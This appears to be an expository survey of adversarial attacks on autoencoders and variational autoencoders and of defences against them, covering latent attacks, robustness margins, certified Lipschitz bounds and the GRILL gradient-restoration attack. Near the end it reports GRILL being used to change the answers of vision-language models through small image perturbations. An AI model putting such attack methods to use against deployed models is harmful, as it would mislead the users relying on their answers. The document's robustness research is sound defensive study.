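A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives a range of possible codes for each image. Its encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for every feature. The program draws a code from the normal distribution with these means and standard deviations, and the decoder turns it into an image. Training minimises the reconstruction loss plus a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far this distribution is from a standard normal one. The decoder can then generate new images from random codes.

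Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, knew of no earlier attacks aimed at autoencoders. They wanted a slightly altered image to come out as a completely different one. When they tried to move the reconstruction directly towards the target, it only became blurred. They therefore attacked the code, minimising

distance between the codes of x + δ and the target + C‖δ‖,

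with C setting how heavily the attack penalises changes to the image. For a VAE they measured the distance between codes by the KL divergence, and for an ordinary autoencoder by the ℓ2 norm.

The researchers ran the attack on 25 pairs of images from each of the MNIST and SVHN data sets, with 100 values of C for each pair. Changes as small as those that fool a classifier left the reconstruction essentially the same. As the change grew, the reconstruction approached the target almost linearly until the two codes matched. The VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders. By adjusting C by hand, the researchers could still find images that looked like the original and gave a reconstruction close to the target.

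Tabacof and colleagues found that the logits of their classifiers also changed roughly in proportion to the distortion. The softmax turned this gradual change into a sudden jump in the probability of the wrong class, which makes classifiers seem to behave differently from autoencoders. Autoencoders may therefore seem more robust partly because an attacker has to change a whole output image, while a classifier fails as soon as one score overtakes another.

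#### A compressed message

*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) described a situation in which such an attack would matter. Two people share a VAE and save bandwidth by sending each other codes instead of images. An attacker who also has the VAE publishes an altered picture of a kitten. The sender sees a kitten and sends the picture's code, but the receiver's decoder produces a different picture, such as a request for money.

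They compared three attacks:

- The classifier attack trains a classifier on the codes and then fools it in the usual way.
- The output attack moves the reconstruction towards that of a target image.
- The latent attack moves the code towards that of a target image, or towards the average code of a target class.

The table gives the average size of the changes for a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained alongside a network that learns to distinguish reconstructions from real images. The times are for 1,000 adversarial examples.

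| Attack | MNIST, ℓ2 change | MNIST, time | SVHN, ℓ2 change | SVHN, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 s | 1.77 | 274 s |
| Output | 3.68 | 734 s | 2.36 | 895 s |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 s | 2.80 | 242 s |

The latent attack was the best overall. On SVHN, about 85 of 100 altered images came out as convincing zeros, compared with only about 5 for the output attack. The classifier attack's small changes on SVHN are misleading, because Kos and colleagues could not find a setting at which it worked there. On MNIST, the classifier attack fooled its classifier every time, but many of the reconstructions still did not show the target digit. The output attack is slow because every step runs the decoder as well as the encoder.

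Random noise of the same size did not significantly change the MNIST reconstructions, so these models were also especially vulnerable to changes in particular directions. But the adversarial changes were large. An ℓ2 length of 2.96 on MNIST is a root-mean-square change of about 27/255 per pixel, nearly twice what Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool small MNIST classifiers. The comparison is rough because the models and attacks differ, but it agrees with the finding that autoencoders are harder to attack.

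### Defences for variational autoencoders

The random codes of a VAE make robustness harder to define, because even an unaltered image gives a different reconstruction each time. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, call a VAE robust to a change if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to lie within a chosen distance ρ of the reconstruction from the original image's mean code. The robustness margin of an image is the largest ℓ2 change for which this still holds. To first order, they proved that the margin is at least

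(smallest s_i(x)) · Φ⁻¹(P) / ‖J_μ(x)‖_F.

P is the probability that the reconstruction of an unaltered image stays within ρ. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so it is 0 at P = 0.5 and about 1.28 at P = 0.9. J_μ is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean. If the smallest standard deviation is 0.2, P is 0.9 and the Jacobian's norm is 0.5, the bound is 0.51, and halving the norm would double it.

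Judging by the formula, the contractive penalty should help, but Camuto and colleagues found that penalising the Jacobian made their VAEs worse at generating images. They instead increased the noise in the code by adding a constant to every standard deviation, and the measured margins grew. But too much noise pushes P below one half, and the reconstruction is then unreliable even without an attack.

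The β-VAE can also change the encoder's standard deviations and its Jacobian. It multiplies the KL divergence in the training loss by a number β, and a larger β pulls the codes of all images towards the same distribution. Camuto and colleagues found that a larger β increased the standard deviations, reduced the Jacobian and widened the margins on MNIST. In an approximation of the β-VAE's loss, β multiplies a term that contains the encoder's Jacobian, so a larger β acts partly as a contractive penalty.

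Researchers originally developed the β-VAE and similar methods for disentangling, which means making each feature of the code correspond to one recognisable property, such as hair colour. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) found in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* that these methods made VAEs more robust but worsened their reconstructions. Applying the same methods to hierarchical VAEs, which have codes at several levels, gave robust models with much better reconstructions.

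#### Certified bounds

The margin above is a first-order estimate that researchers can compute only after training. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021) wanted a guarantee they could choose in advance, so they built a limit on the Lipschitz constant into each layer of the encoder and decoder. Each forward pass adjusts every weight matrix so that it cannot lengthen any vector, then multiplies the layer's output by a fixed factor. The product of these factors is the limit on each network's Lipschitz constant.

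Let a be the constant of the decoder, b that of the encoder's mean, and s a fixed vector of standard deviations. For any image, two reconstructions, one with and one without the attack, lie within ρ of each other with probability greater than q if the ℓ2 length of the change is below

√((1 − q)(ρ/a)² − 4‖s‖₂²) / b.

Barrett and colleagues used ρ = 8 and q = 0.5 in their experiments. With ‖s‖₂ = 0.1, the formula guarantees a margin of 0.22 when both constants are 5, but only 0.05 when both are 10. Their theorem includes a second bound, which is lower at these settings.

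These guarantees are weak in practice. On MNIST, a change of length 0.22 is a root-mean-square change of about 2/255 per pixel, less than a tenth of what Kos and colleagues used in their attacks. The guarantees also let the reconstruction move a long way. A distance of 8 is about 0.29 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reconstruction may move even farther almost half of the time.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the models' margins by attacking them. These margins were always larger than the guaranteed ones, as they should be, and larger on average than those of an ordinary VAE. Useful Lipschitz constants ranged from about 5 to 10. Reconstructions became too poor below that range, and the models were about as easy to attack as ordinary VAEs above it. The experiments used small, fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format.

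### Layers that block the attacker's gradient

All these results except the certified bounds depend on how strong the attacks were. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, argue that earlier attacks often failed because they lacked a usable gradient, a form of gradient masking that made autoencoders look more robust than they were.

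The proposed cause is near-zero singular values in the weight matrices. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of each layer's weight matrix. If a layer has singular values of 10 and 0.0001, it makes one part of the gradient ten times larger and the other ten thousand times smaller. After several such layers, little may be left to guide the attack. Autoencoders are prone to this because the encoder must compress many input values into fewer features.

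One difficulty with this explanation is that, to first order, a direction that carries almost no gradient backwards through a layer also carries almost no damage forwards. The lost gradient can matter only because the network is nonlinear. A change that moves the early layers' activations a long way may reach a region where the later layers respond strongly, and the gradient at the starting point does not show this.

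Their attack, GRILL, therefore also rewards movement inside the network. Let D be the distance between the clean and attacked reconstructions, and d_k the distance between the outputs of layer k for the two images. GRILL maximises

D · (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_{n−1}), where n is the number of layers.

By the product rule, the gradient of D Σ d_k is (Σ d_k)∇D + D Σ ∇d_k. If the gradient of D vanishes in the later layers, the attack can still make progress using the gradients of the early distances d_k. Multiplying by D gives these gradients more weight when the reconstruction is also changing. In tests on two of the models, maximising only the sum of the d_k did less damage than maximising the product.

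Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested five autoencoders, including a hierarchical VAE (NVAE), one with a diffusion model as its decoder (DiffAE) and one that learns by filling in hidden patches (MAE). TC-VAE is a relative of the β-VAE. For each setting, the researchers looked for a single change that would damage every image's reconstruction, and measured the average ℓ2 damage on 2,000 images. The last two columns show how much more damage GRILL did than the best older attack.

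| Model | Data | ℓ∞ budgets | Near-zero singular values | Without a defence | With a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | celebrity faces | 0.025–0.05 | in many layers | 38.11–56.66% | up to 101.99% |
| DiffAE | faces | 0.21–0.30 | in the last encoder layer | 13.89–16.31% | up to 15.30% |
| TC-VAE | celebrity faces | 0.04–0.07 | no extreme cases | up to 12.66% | up to 34.96% |
| β-VAE | celebrity faces | 0.04–0.07 | no extreme cases | about equal | up to 77.59% |
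| MAE | ImageNet | 0.05–0.09 | no extreme cases | about equal | no gain |

The defence moves each code towards more probable codes before decoding, and the attacks in the last column took it into account.

Without the defence, GRILL's largest gains were on the two models with near-zero singular values, as the explanation predicts. Histograms of the gradients on both models also support the explanation, with the older attacks' gradients concentrated near zero and GRILL's larger and more spread out. But GRILL also did better on TC-VAE, which had no layers with near-zero singular values, so restoring lost gradients is probably not its only advantage.

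The comparison on NVAE and DiffAE included no older attacks except those on the code, because running the decoders at every step took too much computation. An attack on the reconstruction might have narrowed the gap. DiffAE's budgets are also very large. If its pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget in the table is about 54/255.

The older attacks seem to have been adequate for simpler, undefended models, since GRILL did no more damage to the β-VAE than they did. Claims of robustness deserve more suspicion when they concern large hierarchical models or models with a defence that acts on the code. One such claim is that hierarchical VAEs combine robustness with good reconstructions, because its evidence comes from older attacks. The certified bounds of Barrett and colleagues do not depend on any attack.

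Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also attacked two models that answer questions about images, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, with budgets of 0.0005 to 0.005. On 300 images, GRILL changed the meaning of Gemma 3's answers more than five other attacks did. They reported only individual examples for Qwen 2.5. GRILL needs access to the model's weights and does not apply directly to autoencoders with discrete codes.

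### When another system uses the autoencoder

Many autoencoders are part of a larger system, and a stable reconstruction may not protect the other parts. Researchers showed in 2025 that a classifier that takes the autoencoder's code or reconstruction as input may still be vulnerable even when the reconstruction loss under attack is small.

An autoencoder can reconstruct images accurately under attack and still leave a classifier that uses it vulnerable. Suppose the classifier reads the reconstruction, and no allowed attack can move the reconstruction more than 0.01 from the original image, so the squared-error loss under attack is at most 0.0001. If the classifier is linear with weights (300, 400) and gives the original image a score of 2, its boundary is 2/500 = 0.004 away from that image, so the remaining error can still flip the label. Now suppose the classifier reads the code instead.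 If the decoder ignores one of the code's features, an attacker can change that feature as much as the encoder allows without affecting the reconstruction, and the classifier may depend on that feature.

Detectors that use reconstruction error to flag unusual inputs are open to attack, because an attacker can look for changes that keep the error low. Researchers found in 2025 that small changes to the input can also alter which features a sparse autoencoder detects in a language model.
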